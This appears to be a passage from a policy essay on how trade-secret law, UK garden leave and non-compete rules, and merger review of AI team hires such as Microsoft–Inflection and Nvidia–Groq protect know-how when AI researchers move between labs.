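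According to the indictment, Google noticed in early December 2023 that Ding had uploaded more files while he was in China. He told a Google investigator that he had wanted a record of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted the company's material. Less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer. Google found the earlier uploads only after his resignation on 26 December, more than eighteen months after they began. It searched his network history after learning that he had presented himself to investors as Zhisuan's chief executive.

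A grand jury indicted Ding in March 2024, and in February 2025 a new indictment raised the charges to fourteen counts, with one count of theft and one of economic espionage for each of seven categories of secrets. Bloomberg Law's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026) reported that his lawyer told the trial jury Ding "apparently intended to do stuff that he never actually did". On 29 January 2026, after an eleven-day trial and three hours of deliberation, the jury convicted him on every count.

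#### Why the espionage convictions fell

On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria set aside the seven espionage convictions and left the seven theft convictions standing (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Prosecutors had told the jury that Ding committed the theft between May 2022 and April 2023, when he made the uploads. But their evidence that he hoped to work with the Chinese state came mostly from the last months of 2023, when he applied to a Shanghai government programme that recruits technical talent and looked for business with state-controlled bodies. A person must have the intent when committing the crime, and Chhabria did not think a reasonable jury could infer Ding's intent in April from what he did in September.

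In June Chhabria had found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant the uploads to benefit himself and Zhisuan (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026)). That was enough for theft under section 1832. On espionage, he wrote that the evidence suggested only that by late 2023 Ding had formed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026)). He saw no sign that Ding's Chinese colleagues worked for the state, or that Ding planned to hand secrets to anyone who did.

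Prosecutors argued that the uploads and the December 2023 download were one continuing crime, which would have brought the intent and the act together. Chhabria replied that they had never told the jury that the download was itself a theft. Ding's lawyer said they could have fixed this at trial "with a few sentences". If so, prosecutors in the next case can avoid the mistake by charging the later act separately. But they would still have to prove a link to the state, and many AI researchers who move to China will join private companies. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* notes that a commercial recipient in China is not the Chinese government. Section 1831 depends on that distinction, though a policymaker in Washington may see little practical difference between the two.

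#### Sentence, appeals and sanctions

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than twelve months in prison, with two years of supervised release, more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine. Each theft count carries up to ten years in prison, but NDTV Profit gives the standard range in his case as zero to six months. Federal guidelines for theft depend heavily on the loss in dollars, so a range that low suggests that the court attributed little monetary loss to the copying. Chhabria exceeded that range because he considered the crime a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". The defence had asked for three months of home confinement, arguing that Ding would never again hold a position of trust at a technology company and might have to leave the United States, where he is a permanent resident.

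Ding has appealed his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and the Justice Department has appealed to restore the espionage counts. Because the jury had already convicted him on those counts, an appeal court could reinstate the verdict without a new trial.

On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and on MiraclePlus, a start-up incubator that had given Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake. It also sanctioned three other entities linked to MiraclePlus. China's commerce ministry promised "necessary measures" in reply, according to the Associated Press's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

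The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which became law in January 2023, authorizes the sanctions. It covers foreign people and companies that knowingly commit or benefit from a significant theft of American trade secrets, if the theft threatens national security or the economy. The president must choose at least five penalties for such a company from a list that includes freezing its assets in the United States and restricting exports to it. The government first used the law in February 2026, against a Russian broker of hacking tools (The National Law Review's *What Every Multinational Should Know About… The First Use of Economic Sanctions* (2026)).

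Sanctions can reach companies that American courts usually cannot. In July 2026 the Justice Department dropped its fifteen-year-old espionage case against Pangang, a Chinese state-owned industrial group (Sidley, *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*, 2026). The State Department, by contrast, needed no trial to act against MiraclePlus. Zhisuan itself was probably unaffected, since Ding's lawyers had told the court in September that it was defunct. The more useful effect may be on other investors, who now have a reason to ask where a founder's technical documents came from.

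### Files, memory and skill

Trade secret law worked best when the dispute was over files. Waymo got Levandowski removed from lidar work, xAI got an order over Li's devices within days, and a jury took three hours to convict Ding. Each case had a record of copying, or at least an allegation specific enough to check. But a record helps only if someone checks it. A supplier's misdirected email helped lead Waymo to sue, and Google missed Ding's uploads for more than a year. Exit paperwork did not help either. Ding signed a false statement about what he had kept, and xAI alleges that Li did the same.

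In principle, the law also protects remembered secrets. In 1999 Washington State's highest court held that an insurance agent who memorised his employer's confidential client list had misappropriated it just as if he had taken a copy. In the AI cases, though, nobody has won on memory alone. The closest attempt was xAI's claim about Li's interview presentation, which failed because xAI could not connect it to anything OpenAI had done or known. Knowledge of failed experiments is even harder to pursue, because a lab that uses it to skip a doomed training run leaves no evidence that it ever considered one.

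Trade secret law does not cover general skill, and people who hold this view think it shouldn't. The engineers who went from xAI to OpenAI were free to use everything they had learned about running large training jobs, except trade secrets. Even Zhisuan's sales pitch relied partly on skill. "We have experience with Google's ten-thousand-card computational power platform," Ding wrote in a document for investors. If he had resigned in 2022 with no files and made the same pitch, prosecutors would have had little to charge him with. It is doubtful that he could have built the system from memory, and he seems to have thought the documents were worth spending a year copying.

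Theft law works best for things too large to remember. Researchers who follow the news now know that copying files is dangerous, so a sensible one will leave with only what is in their head. Nobody can memorise the weights of a frontier model, and few people could reproduce a chip design or a large body of code from memory. The threat of prosecution does much less to protect a short idea that saves a competitor months of work, because the idea is easy to remember.

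This approach can also harm honest people. A company with a grievance can sue former employees on weak evidence, and they will need lawyers even if it loses. Prosecutors can be selective as well. In April 2025 Chhabria remarked that he "can't shake the feeling" that the government would not have charged Ding if another country had been involved, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*, though he later rejected a claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent. In 2022 the Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a programme of such prosecutions, after critics complained that it cast suspicion on scientists of Chinese origin. AI labs employ many researchers born in China, and some may leave if they expect the same suspicion.

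### How long the cases took

| Engineer | Copying | First court order or charge | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levandowski | December 2015 | May 2017: order keeping him off lidar work | Sentenced August 2020, pardoned January 2021 |
| Ding | May 2022 to April 2023 | March 2024: indictment | Sentenced September 2026, appeals pending |
| Li | July 2025, as xAI alleges | September 2025: restraining order | Civil suit continuing in June 2026 |

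Gilson estimated that knowledge in a fast-moving industry stays useful for a year or two. The restraining order against Li came within six weeks of the alleged copying, well within that period. The order against Levandowski came after seventeen months, by which time he had founded a company, sold it and run Uber's programme for most of a year. The sentences in both criminal cases came more than four years after the copying began, when much of the stolen material was presumably out of date.

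Criminal punishment this late can deter others, but it cannot protect a secret while the secret is still valuable. An early injunction can protect it if the employer discovers the copying quickly and has evidence. If a researcher has copied nothing, the employer usually has no grounds for an injunction in California, and the researcher can start at the new lab immediately.

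## The case for paid waiting periods: garden leave in the United Kingdom

In the United Kingdom, an AI lab can make a departing researcher wait before joining a competitor, even if the researcher has copied nothing. Former employees of Google DeepMind, which is headquartered in London, say it has kept some people out of competing labs for as long as a year while still paying them.

Defenders of garden leave consider the delay a fair condition of access to secrets, as long as the employer keeps paying the researcher, who is free to work anywhere afterwards. A lab can seldom prove that someone used a secret from memory, but it can delay the researcher's next job until the secret is out of date. A lab may also be more willing to share its plans with staff if it knows that leavers will have to wait.

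Damien Couture, a quantitative trader in London, thinks non-competes are "perfectly fine, up to a year", even though a dispute over one cost him almost £1 million in legal fees, according to The Irish Times' *The career costs of non-competes* (2026). He resigned from Jump Trading, a Chicago firm, and served twelve months' notice. His contract added a non-compete of up to a year, and Jump sued him in 2023 when he told it he was joining a competitor. They settled, and he kept the new job. Couture argues that after some point a person retains only skill and experience, which are too imprecise to count as confidential information.

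### Garden leave and non-competes in English law

Someone on garden leave is still an employee and owes the employer loyalty, whereas a non-compete starts when the employment ends. British employers don't have to pay people during a non-compete, and most don't. Germany, France and Italy require payment, which in Germany must be at least half of the person's previous pay.

English courts will hold an employee to a notice period, within limits. In *Evening Standard v Henderson* (1987), the production manager of a London newspaper had promised a year's notice but tried to leave for a competing paper after two months. The Court of Appeal barred him from working for the competitor during the notice period, after the *Evening Standard* agreed to keep paying him. As in the case of the soprano Johanna Wagner, the court could stop him from working for a competitor but could not make him work for his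 employer.

An employer can't always put an employee on garden leave, though. In *William Hill v Tucker* (1998), a senior dealer at the bookmaker William Hill wanted to join a competitor before his six-month notice period ended. His contract did not mention garden leave. The Court of Appeal held that the company had to give him work as well as pay, because his post was specialised and his skills needed regular use, and it refused to keep him from his new job. An AI researcher could make the same argument, so employers now write an express right to impose garden leave into their contracts. The court added that even with such a clause, an employer seeking an injunction must justify the length of the leave much as it would justify a non-compete.

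A non-compete is unenforceable unless the employer shows that it protects a legitimate interest and goes no further than is reasonably necessary. Goodwin Procter's *UK Non-Competes* (2026) lists the usual interests as confidential information, customer relationships and sometimes a stable workforce. Avoiding competition is not a legitimate interest in itself. In *Herbert Morris v Saxelby* (1916), the House of Lords refused to enforce a seven-year restraint on an engineer because the skill he had acquired at work belonged to him.

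Non-competes for researchers may still be enforceable despite that ruling, even though a researcher's value to a competitor is largely skill. In *Littlewoods v Harris* (1977), the Court of Appeal accepted a twelve-month non-compete for a mail-order executive, partly because it is so hard to separate secrets from other knowledge and to prove that someone used what he remembered. California's courts drew the opposite conclusion in *Whyte v. Schlage* and rejected the doctrine of inevitable disclosure.

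The leading modern case is *Tillman v Egon Zehnder* (2019). Mary-Caroline Tillman, a senior executive at the recruitment firm, had promised not to be "engaged, concerned or interested" in a competing business for six months after leaving. She argued that "interested" would stop her from owning even a few shares in a competitor, so the whole clause was too wide to enforce. The Supreme Court agreed that the word made the clause too wide, but deleted it and kept the rest. Courts may do this if the remaining text works without additions and the deletion makes no major change to the overall effect of the restraints. The judgment came more than two years after Tillman left, when the six-month restriction had already expired.

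A judge can delete words from a clause but cannot shorten its waiting period. If a lab sets twelve months and the court thinks six would have been enough, the whole clause fails and the researcher can start the new job at once. That gives labs some reason not to ask for too much. But few employees will risk a lawsuit to test a clause, since the loser generally pays most of the winner's costs.

It is also unclear whether time on garden leave should shorten a non-compete. In *Credit Suisse v Armstrong* (1996), the Court of Appeal declined to subtract it automatically, though it accepted that a very long leave might make a further restraint unreasonable. Many contracts now provide for the subtraction. The Employment Lawyers Association has asked the government to clarify the point, according to Withers' *The Competition And Markets Authority Publishes Response On Reform Of Non-compete Clauses*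 (2026).

Both restraints depend on the employer. A company can waive either one, and it loses the non-compete if it dismisses the employee in breach of contract. An English injunction is also of limited use against a researcher who has moved to Beijing and has no reason to return.

### Google DeepMind's waiting periods

In April 2025, Business Insider reported what former DeepMind employees had told it about their contracts. According to a Greek summary of the report, Liberal.gr's *Η Google πληρώνει υπαλλήλους στην ΑΙ για να μην εργάζονται*, two of them said that six-month non-competes were common, including among people who worked on Google's Gemini models. Some senior researchers had year-long ones. The length depended on factors such as how long someone had worked there and how important they were to the company. Google kept paying employees during the wait.

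It is unclear from these accounts whether the paid months were garden leave, a non-compete or some of each. Researchers might barely notice the difference, but it would matter a great deal under a law that limited only non-competes.

Google told Business Insider that its terms were normal market practice. They are normal, even mild, by the standards of London finance. Portfolio managers at the top hedge funds often wait eighteen months to two years, The Irish Times reports, and usually without pay if the wait is a non-compete. But DeepMind also competes for researchers with San Francisco labs, which cannot impose non-competes.

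The best-known objection came from Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had become a vice president at Microsoft AI. In March 2025 he wrote on X that DeepMind staff contacted him every week in despair, asking how to escape their notice periods and non-competes. He told people not to sign such contracts and said that no American company should have so much power, especially in Europe. Microsoft recruits AI researchers, so he had a commercial reason to want them released, but that does not invalidate the staff's complaints.

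Many of the complaints concern losses that the salary does not cover. Researchers who wait a year miss a year of experiments in a field that changes quickly, and may fall behind their peers in skills. They also postpone any higher pay or stock from the new job. Some former DeepMind employees had considered moving to the United States because of the restraints. A researcher who moved to California could rely on SB 699, though an English court could still rule against them.

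Start-ups that hire these people also lose out, and nobody compensates them. Edward Hughes spent three months on garden leave after leaving DeepMind to co-found Inherent, a London AI start-up. He compared hiring someone on garden leave to buying a star striker who sits on the bench once the season has begun. Alan Chang of Fuse, an energy company, said his chief technology officer, who was changing industry, had his restriction cut from eighteen months to six months of garden leave, but that even six months had slowed the company's growth. Jacomo Corbo of PhysicsX was negotiating over a fifteen-month non-compete and had begun to consider hiring more in America.

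Garden leave also suits large companies better than small ones. A year's salary for a few dozen leavers is a minor expense for Google, but a start-up with twenty employees could hardly afford it for one. Shivchand Jhinku, a lawyer in Sydney, makes a similar argument against banning non-competes, saying that small firms rely on them because they can't match larger competitors' pay.

### How much a wait removes

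A simple model shows what a lab gets for its money. Suppose that a researcher's know-how loses half its value to a competitor every *h* months. After a wait of *m* months, the share of the original value that remains is

2^(−m/h)

If *h* is six, a three-month wait leaves 71% of the value and a twelve-month wait leaves 25%. If *h* is twelve, the same waits leave 84% and 50%.

There seems to be no published measurement of *h* for AI research, so these numbers are only illustrations. Gilson's estimate that knowledge in a fast-moving industry stays useful for a year or two is a rough judgement. A single *h* is also too simple, because some kinds of knowledge lose value faster than others. Facts about a current model, such as its data mix or release date, may be worth little once the next model is out. Skill in running large experiments loses value much more slowly, and the knowledge that a method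 fails may stay useful for as long as others are tempted to try it.

The last column of the table therefore splits the know-how equally into facts, with a half-life of six months, and skill, with a half-life of five years.

| Months waited | All know-how, *h* = 6 | All know-how, *h* = 12 | Half facts, half skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 71% | 84% | 84% |
| 6 | 50% | 71% | 72% |
| 12 | 25% | 50% | 56% |
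| 24 | 6% | 25% | 41% |

In the mixed case, the first year of waiting removes 44 percentage points and the second only 15, because by then most of what is left is skill. This fits Couture's view that a restraint should last no more than about a year. It also fits the rule in *Saxelby*, since an employer that keeps someone waiting after the facts are out of date is mostly holding back skill that belongs to the employee. The last two columns are almost identical for the first six months, so even a lab that tracked how quickly its leavers' knowledge went out of date would need at least a year of data to tell the two cases apart.

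The model also shows why it matters that the employer pays, since the expense gives a lab a reason to end the wait that it would otherwise lack. Suppose that keeping a researcher's know-how from a competitor is worth £1 million to her lab on the day she resigns, that *h* is six and that her pay is £25,000 a month. The first month of waiting removes about £109,000 of that value and the twelfth about £31,000. The fourteenth would remove about £24,000, less than her pay, so the lab would do best to release her after thirteen months.

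However, having to pay a researcher does little to limit how long a rich lab keeps her waiting. In this model, each doubling of the know-how's value lengthens the lab's best wait by *h* months. If the know-how were worth £4 million, the lab would want to hold her for just over two years. The lab would also ignore how the delay harms her and her next employer. Courts and legislators therefore still have to decide how long the wait can be.

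### Plans to change the law

British governments have been considering limits on non-competes since 2016 without passing any. In May 2023 the Conservative government promised a three-month cap but left office the next year without legislating. Mondaq's *Government Announces Reform To Non-competes In Employment Contracts* (2026) notes that some employers responded to the promise by lengthening notice periods.

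The Labour government reopened the question on 26 November 2025. The Department for Business and Trade's *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (2025) estimates that about five million employees in Great Britain have a non-compete, typically of around six months. Its options include a cap on length, possibly varying with company size, a ban on all non-competes, and a ban only for people who earn less than a set salary. Another option combines a ban below the salary threshold with a three-month cap above it. According to the paper, one attraction of the combination is that it would reach well-paid sectors such as technology and AI, where the department had heard that non-competes hold back competition and innovation.

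The paper leaves open whether a ban would increase innovation, because research findings conflict. It predicts that some employers would switch to garden leave, which could benefit workers because they would be paid while they wait. Others might restrict what they tell their staff or take deferred pay away from people who join competitors.

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the competition regulator, backed the combination in February 2026. In its response to the *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts*, the CMA called non-competes a "broad and often blunt form of restriction" and named paid notice periods and garden leave among the more targeted alternatives. It did not call for a complete ban because highly paid employees can negotiate more easily and better afford to wait. It also thought the argument that non-competes protect innovation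 was more likely to hold for these employees.

Financial firms want to keep longer restraints. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Jack Inglis, who heads a hedge fund trade association, called strict time limits "too blunt a tool for such a complicated issue". *The Government Renews Its Pledge To Restrict Non-compete Clauses* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reports that most of the clients it surveyed preferred no change. A cap was the most popular of the government's options, but respondents wanted it set at six or twelve months. The Employment Lawyers Association warned that confidentiality agreements have proved hard to police, so a non-compete may be the only protection that works.

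In September 2026 more than twenty start-up founders made the opposite case in a letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, which Inherent had coordinated. They asked him to ban long restraints and to restrict extended notice periods and garden leave, so they reject paid waiting as well as unpaid. On 9 October Burnham promised to legislate so that non-competes would "no longer be a barrier to hiring" for promising start-ups and growing firms. He did not promise a ban, although some headlines announced one. LBC's *Non-compete clauses which 'trap' workers to be prevented under new law* reported that he called the change a "Bosman ruling for the innovation sector", after the 1995 judgment that let footballers change clubs freely when their contracts ended.

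The autumn Budget confirmed that the planned law would cover the whole economy, but A&O Shearman's *Budget 2026* (2026) found no decision on a ban, a cap, a salary threshold or a duty to pay people during a restraint. The government said it would consult on other restrictive practices and set out its detailed position in early 2027. Burnham had complained that workers were "held back and unpaid". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *PM Announces Plans To Restrict The Use Of Non-competes* (2026) suggests that this could signal new interest in mandatory pay, on which the 2025 paper had not sought views. The existing law was unchanged at the end of November 2026.

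### What a three-month cap would do to DeepMind

Suppose DeepMind holds a senior researcher to a twelve-month non-compete, and she earns more than any salary threshold the government is likely to choose. The options in the working paper would affect her as follows.

| Option | Longest non-compete DeepMind could enforce |
|---|---|
| Three-month cap for all employers | Three months |
| Three months for large employers, six for small ones | Three months |
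| Complete ban | None |
| Ban below a salary threshold only | Twelve months, if a court finds it reasonable |
| Ban below a threshold, three-month cap above it | Three months |

A cap that varied with company size would let a small start-up hold its researchers for twice as long as DeepMind could. The government meant this to help young companies keep their staff, but other start-ups would also find it harder to hire from them.

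If *h* is six months, cutting a twelve-month wait to three months would raise the share of know-how that reaches the competitor from 25% to 71%. For the many DeepMind employees with six-month terms, the share would rise from 50% to 71%. In the mixed case the share would rise less, from 56% to 84% for the senior researcher and from 72% to 84% for the others.

These figures assume that DeepMind would not respond to the caps. The working paper's caps cover only non-competes, so DeepMind could require nine months' notice, put the researcher on garden leave throughout and then apply a three-month non-compete. She would still wait twelve months. Google reportedly pays its leavers already, so the switch might cost it little beyond benefits and any stock that vests while she remains an employee. An employer that relies on unpaid non-competes would have to start paying, as supporters of paid waiting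 want.

Couture's old contract at Jump combined a year's notice with a year's non-compete, for a possible wait of twenty-four months. Because of the long notice period, capping the non-compete at three months would still have left a wait of fifteen months. With a half-life *h* of six months, the share of know-how remaining at the end of the wait would rise only from 6% to 18%.

DeepMind could not lengthen existing employees' notice periods without their agreement, and researchers who already resent the terms might refuse or ask for more money. If a researcher left early, DeepMind would need an injunction, and under *William Hill v Tucker* it would have to persuade a judge that nine months of garden leave was no longer than it needed to protect its secrets. The judge would probably also take the three-month non-compete into account.

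The government may also limit garden leave. *Велика Британія планує скасувати правила неконкуренції, що розлютили ШІ стартапи* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said after Burnham's speech that the government would look at long notice periods as well. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks a cap on notice periods is possible, to stop employers from using garden leave to get around the new limits. If Parliament capped both notice and non-competes at three months, DeepMind could keep a researcher from joining a rival for at most six months, which former staff say is already the usual wait for many of its employees. Only the senior researchers with year-long terms would be free sooner.

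## The case for reviewing team hires as acquisitions

A non-compete or garden leave restricts one person at a time, and the old employer can waive it for money. In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost everyone who worked at Inflection AI, a Californian start-up that trained its own models. Microsoft also paid Inflection to give up any legal claims over the hiring, and neither company called the deal a takeover.

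Competition officials in London and several American senators think such deals are takeovers in substance. They argue that a young AI company consists mostly of its team, so if most of the team moves to one buyer, the business has moved too, even if the old company keeps its name, its patents and a few staff. In their view, the buyer should face the same review as if it had bought the shares. Lawyers call this kind of team hire an acqui-hire, or a reverse acqui-hire when the old company continues to exist.

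People who support reviewing team hires as acquisitions can still accept that individual researchers should move freely. Besides what each member knows, a team that leaves together takes its shared plans and habits, and its knowledge of who is good at what, which no single member could bring to a new employer. The review applies to the hiring company, so it does not require anyone to sign a non-compete.

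### What Microsoft got from Inflection

Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman founded Inflection in 2022. Its main product was Pi, a chatbot designed to be a friendly companion. On 19 March 2024 Microsoft announced that it had hired Suleyman to run its consumer AI division, with Simonyan as chief scientist, and that much of their team would join them. The UK's CMA opened a formal inquiry on 16 July and cleared the deal on 4 September, according to its *Microsoft / Inflection inquiry* (2024) page.

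The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) gives its full reasons and lists the agreements, but the headcounts and all the sums of money are blacked out. Besides making job offers, Microsoft bought a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property, so Inflection could go on using the technology and selling it to others. Microsoft also increased a credit line it had already given Inflection, and promised to lend back some of the engineers for a time because the people left at Inflection needed their help.

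Microsoft also paid Inflection and its shareholders to waive any claims over the hiring of the staff, and made the job offers conditional on that waiver. Press reports at the time put the payment for the waiver at about $30 million and the licence fee at about $620 million.

### When a team counts as an enterprise

UK merger law applies when two "enterprises" cease to be distinct. The Enterprise Act 2002 defines an enterprise as the activities of a business, or part of them, so the CMA can find a merger even if no company has changed hands.

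The leading case, from 2015, concerned SeaFrance, a bankrupt ferry company. Eurotunnel had bought three of its ships, and a workers' cooperative with many of the former crew ran them. The Supreme Court upheld a finding that Eurotunnel had acquired an enterprise, although the ferries had stopped sailing months before the purchase. It contrasted an enterprise with "bare assets", meaning what a buyer could have got by buying equipment and hiring staff separately on the open market.

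The CMA therefore asked whether Microsoft had gained more than it could have by recruiting on the open market, and whether the extra came from these people having already worked together at Inflection. It answered yes to both. Microsoft had gained a team with projects, priorities and ways of working already in place, and the team continued its consumer AI work there. The CMA concluded that the staff and their know-how would have been enough without any other assets. It thought the licence strengthened the case, but did not need to rely on the computing clusters that Microsoft also gained access to. It reasoned that AI technology dates quickly, so a lab's intellectual property soon loses its value unless people with the right skills keep developing it.

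Microsoft rejected all this, arguing that each employee had chosen individually to resign, that no offer depended on anyone else's acceptance, and that hiring from another company is a normal part of a free labour market. The CMA replied that the core of the team had moved, whatever the form of the contracts. Microsoft also said it had taken the licence only so that its new staff could use what they knew without being sued. That explanation was close to the CMA's concern that the team could go on using its know-how at Microsoft.

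Microsoft's better argument was that Inflection had kept Pi, its users and its intellectual property, and so still controlled its own future. The CMA thought it was enough that part of the business had moved. Inflection survived under a new chief executive by turning to business customers. In August 2024 it announced that it would limit free use of Pi.

The CMA also had to find a sufficient connection to the UK. Inflection earned too little there to meet the turnover test, so the CMA used the alternative, which requires the merging businesses to supply together at least 25% of some product in the UK. It measured shares of visits to chatbot websites in February 2024. Microsoft's Copilot and Inflection's Pi each had less than 5%, and the total passed 25% only because the CMA counted OpenAI's ChatGPT as Microsoft's, reasoning that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI. If the hirer had been a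 lab with no popular chatbot in the UK, the CMA would probably have had no power to review the same hiring deal. Parliament has since added a test that does not require the two businesses to overlap, but it applies only if one of them already has a third of a UK market and more than £350 million in UK turnover.

### Why the CMA cleared the deal

After deciding that it could review the deal, the CMA asked whether the deal might substantially lessen competition. Pi ranked tenth of the fourteen chatbots the CMA compared, and its share was not growing, while several competitors' shares were. Inflection believed it led the field in emotional intelligence, but most competitors had no view on this, and several said they were not focusing on emotional intelligence. Microsoft's internal documents rarely mentioned Inflection as a competitor. Inflection's plan to sell models to businesses was at an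 early stage, and potential customers did not find its models more attractive than established ones.

The CMA accepted that Inflection had a talented team. But merger review is about customers, and Inflection had too few for its disappearance to matter. A government worried about the spread of AI capability would ask what the team knew and who would now have that knowledge. A small lab with an important training method and no customers would get through a merger review easily, even if the government distrusted the buyer.

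### Amazon, Google and Nvidia

Amazon made a similar deal in June 2024. It hired David Luan, who ran the start-up Adept, along with several co-founders and other staff, and took a non-exclusive licence for a reported $330 million. The FTC asked Amazon about the deal informally that summer, but has announced no action.

In August 2024 Google took a licence from Character.AI, another chatbot company, and hired both founders and part of the research team. Most of the staff stayed. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer joins OpenAI after two-year return stint* puts the deal at $2.7 billion, while Hindustan Times' *Star Google researcher joins OpenAI in coup for ChatGPT creator* reports that it valued the company at $2.5 billion. Bloomberg reported in May 2025 that the Justice Department was examining whether Google had structured the deal to avoid a review, but no outcome is public.

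Nvidia's deal with Groq, which designs chips for running AI models, was much larger. In December 2025 Nvidia took a non-exclusive licence to Groq's technology and hired its founder and chief executive, Jonathan Ross, its chief operating officer, Sunny Madra, and other executives. Reuters valued the deal at roughly $17 billion and other reports put it closer to $20 billion, according to The National Law Review's *Nvidia-Groq AI Deal*. Investors had last valued Groq at about $7 billion.

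By headcount, the Inflection deal looks most like a takeover. But Google reportedly paid about four times as much as Microsoft for a much smaller part of a company's staff, so a rule based only on headcount would have missed the more expensive deal. If the rule were based only on price, reviewers would have to separate what the buyer paid for the people from what it paid for the licence.

### Noam Shazeer leaves again

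Noam Shazeer joined Google in 2000 and co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. He left in 2021, after Google decided not to release a chatbot he had built, and co-founded Character.AI. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2024 that getting him back was a key motive for Google's deal with the company, according to Hindustan Times' *Google spent $2.7 billion to rehire AI legend Noam Shazeer*. Google made him a co-leader of its Gemini models.

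Shazeer announced on 17 June 2026 that he was joining OpenAI (Moyo, 2026, *OpenAI hires Google AI chief Noam Shazeer*). OpenAI put him in charge of research on model architecture. The Standard's *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI* noted that he had been back at Google for less than two years. Google publicly thanked him and wished him well.

Google could have done little else. No California court would have enforced an ordinary non-compete against him. If Google had bought Character.AI outright, it might have obtained a valid non-compete under the state's exception for people who sell a business. Google took a licence instead, so it may have had none to enforce. Even a valid non-compete might have covered only chatbots like Character.AI's, not research at OpenAI.

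Shazeer's career complicates the argument for both sides. Google paid $2.7 billion largely for him and lost him within two years, so it is hard to say that it acquired him. But Google kept the licence, the other researchers and whatever he had added to Gemini by then. A review in 2024 would have examined the move from Character.AI to Google, but no merger authority would have had any reason to examine his move to OpenAI, which he apparently made alone.

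### American policy in 2026

Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, companies must notify the FTC and the Justice Department before large purchases of stock or assets, then wait while the agencies decide whether to investigate. Hiring people does not trigger this requirement, and taking a non-exclusive licence generally does not either. A company can therefore do both without notifying the agencies in advance.

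In January 2026 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told Bloomberg that the agency had begun examining whether companies were structuring deals in this way to avoid scrutiny. In February Elizabeth Warren, Richard Blumenthal and a third Democratic senator wrote to both agencies. They called the deals "de facto mergers", as The Indian Express' *US regulators are investigating Nvidia's licensing deal with Groq* reported, and asked the agencies to "block or reverse" them. Mondaq's *AI acquihires under fire* cautions that whether existing law covers such deals is an open question.

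On 25 March the FTC (2026) and the Justice Department asked for public comments on merger filings. They said they had seen more unreported deals that combine a licence with hiring and leave the old company "intact but not competitively viable". The next day the FTC's top antitrust official said such deals appeared to have no purpose except to avoid the reporting rules, according to Koenig (2026). In May the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2026), a trade group whose members include Amazon and Google, argued that the agencies should not extend filing duties to deals the statute does not cover.

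The agencies have not yet proposed a rule. According to the law firm Paul Weiss (2026), they were already working on a replacement for a longer filing form that took effect in February 2025 and that a federal court struck down a year later. Their appeal of that ruling is on hold until 31 December while they consider the comments, according to The National Law Review's *Companies Affected by Massive Mergers*. Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026, so the senators' party will be able to hold hearings on team hires, but it can't order the agencies to bring a case.

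The nearest thing to a test case is Nvidia's deal with Groq. *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* (Stanciuc, 10 September 2026) reported that the department was examining whether the companies had designed the deal to avoid review. The Indian Express adds that the inquiry began soon after the December announcement and that the department has sent Nvidia a formal demand for information. The newspaper's sources said that the department might fine Nvidia but would probably not require it to undo the deal, and might find no wrongdoing.

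A fine would be unlikely to deter a company of Nvidia's size. On 3 November a court approved the largest penalty ever for failing to file, a combined $12 million from two medical device companies, Edwards Lifesciences and Genesis MedTech. That is less than 0.1 per cent of the lowest estimate of what Nvidia paid.

### Referrals to the European Commission

The European Commission normally reviews only mergers between companies with large sales. Member states can also refer smaller deals to it under Article 22 of the EU's Merger Regulation. Seven of them asked the Commission to examine Microsoft's deal with Inflection, and the Commission considered the deal a merger because it gave Microsoft everything needed to take over Inflection's market position.

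The Commission never examined the Inflection deal. On 3 September 2024, the day before the CMA cleared it, the EU's Court of Justice held in a case about the biotechnology companies Illumina and Grail that a member state may not refer a merger it has no power to review itself. The seven states withdrew their requests. Germany's competition authority later said that the hiring and the licence together amounted to a merger under German law too, but that Inflection had done too little business in Germany for the authority to act.

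Referral still works if a member state has the power to call in small deals. Italy used such a power in 2024 to refer Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli software company, and the Commission cleared the deal. That was an ordinary acquisition. On team hires, the outgoing head of the Commission's competition department reportedly said that the Commission was encouraging member states to refer deals below the EU's thresholds, according to Mondaq. The Commission has also overhauled its merger guidelines for the first time in twenty years, according to Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026). But such guidelines explain how the Commission assesses mergers it can already review, and only the regulation itself can widen that range.

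### Objections to reviewing team hires

American merger law forbids a company to acquire another's "stock" or "assets" if doing so may substantially lessen competition. Critics of review say that employees are neither. An employer doesn't own its staff, who can leave at any time, so it has nothing to transfer to a buyer. The agencies can challenge a deal that nobody had to report, Mondaq notes, but they would still have to show that the buyer acquired stock or assets. Courts have sometimes read "assets" broadly, and in 1960 a federal court in New York held that a licence to distribute films to television was an asset. No court seems to have decided whether a team's collective know-how is one.

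Antitrust law has a separate, narrow rule against predatory hiring. In *Universal Analytics v. MacNeal-Schwendler* (1990), a software company complained that its larger competitor had hired away several of its key engineers. The federal appeals court that covers California held that such hiring is unlawful if the competitor hires people to keep them from its rival rather than to use them. Microsoft, Google and Nvidia all plainly wanted to use the people they hired.

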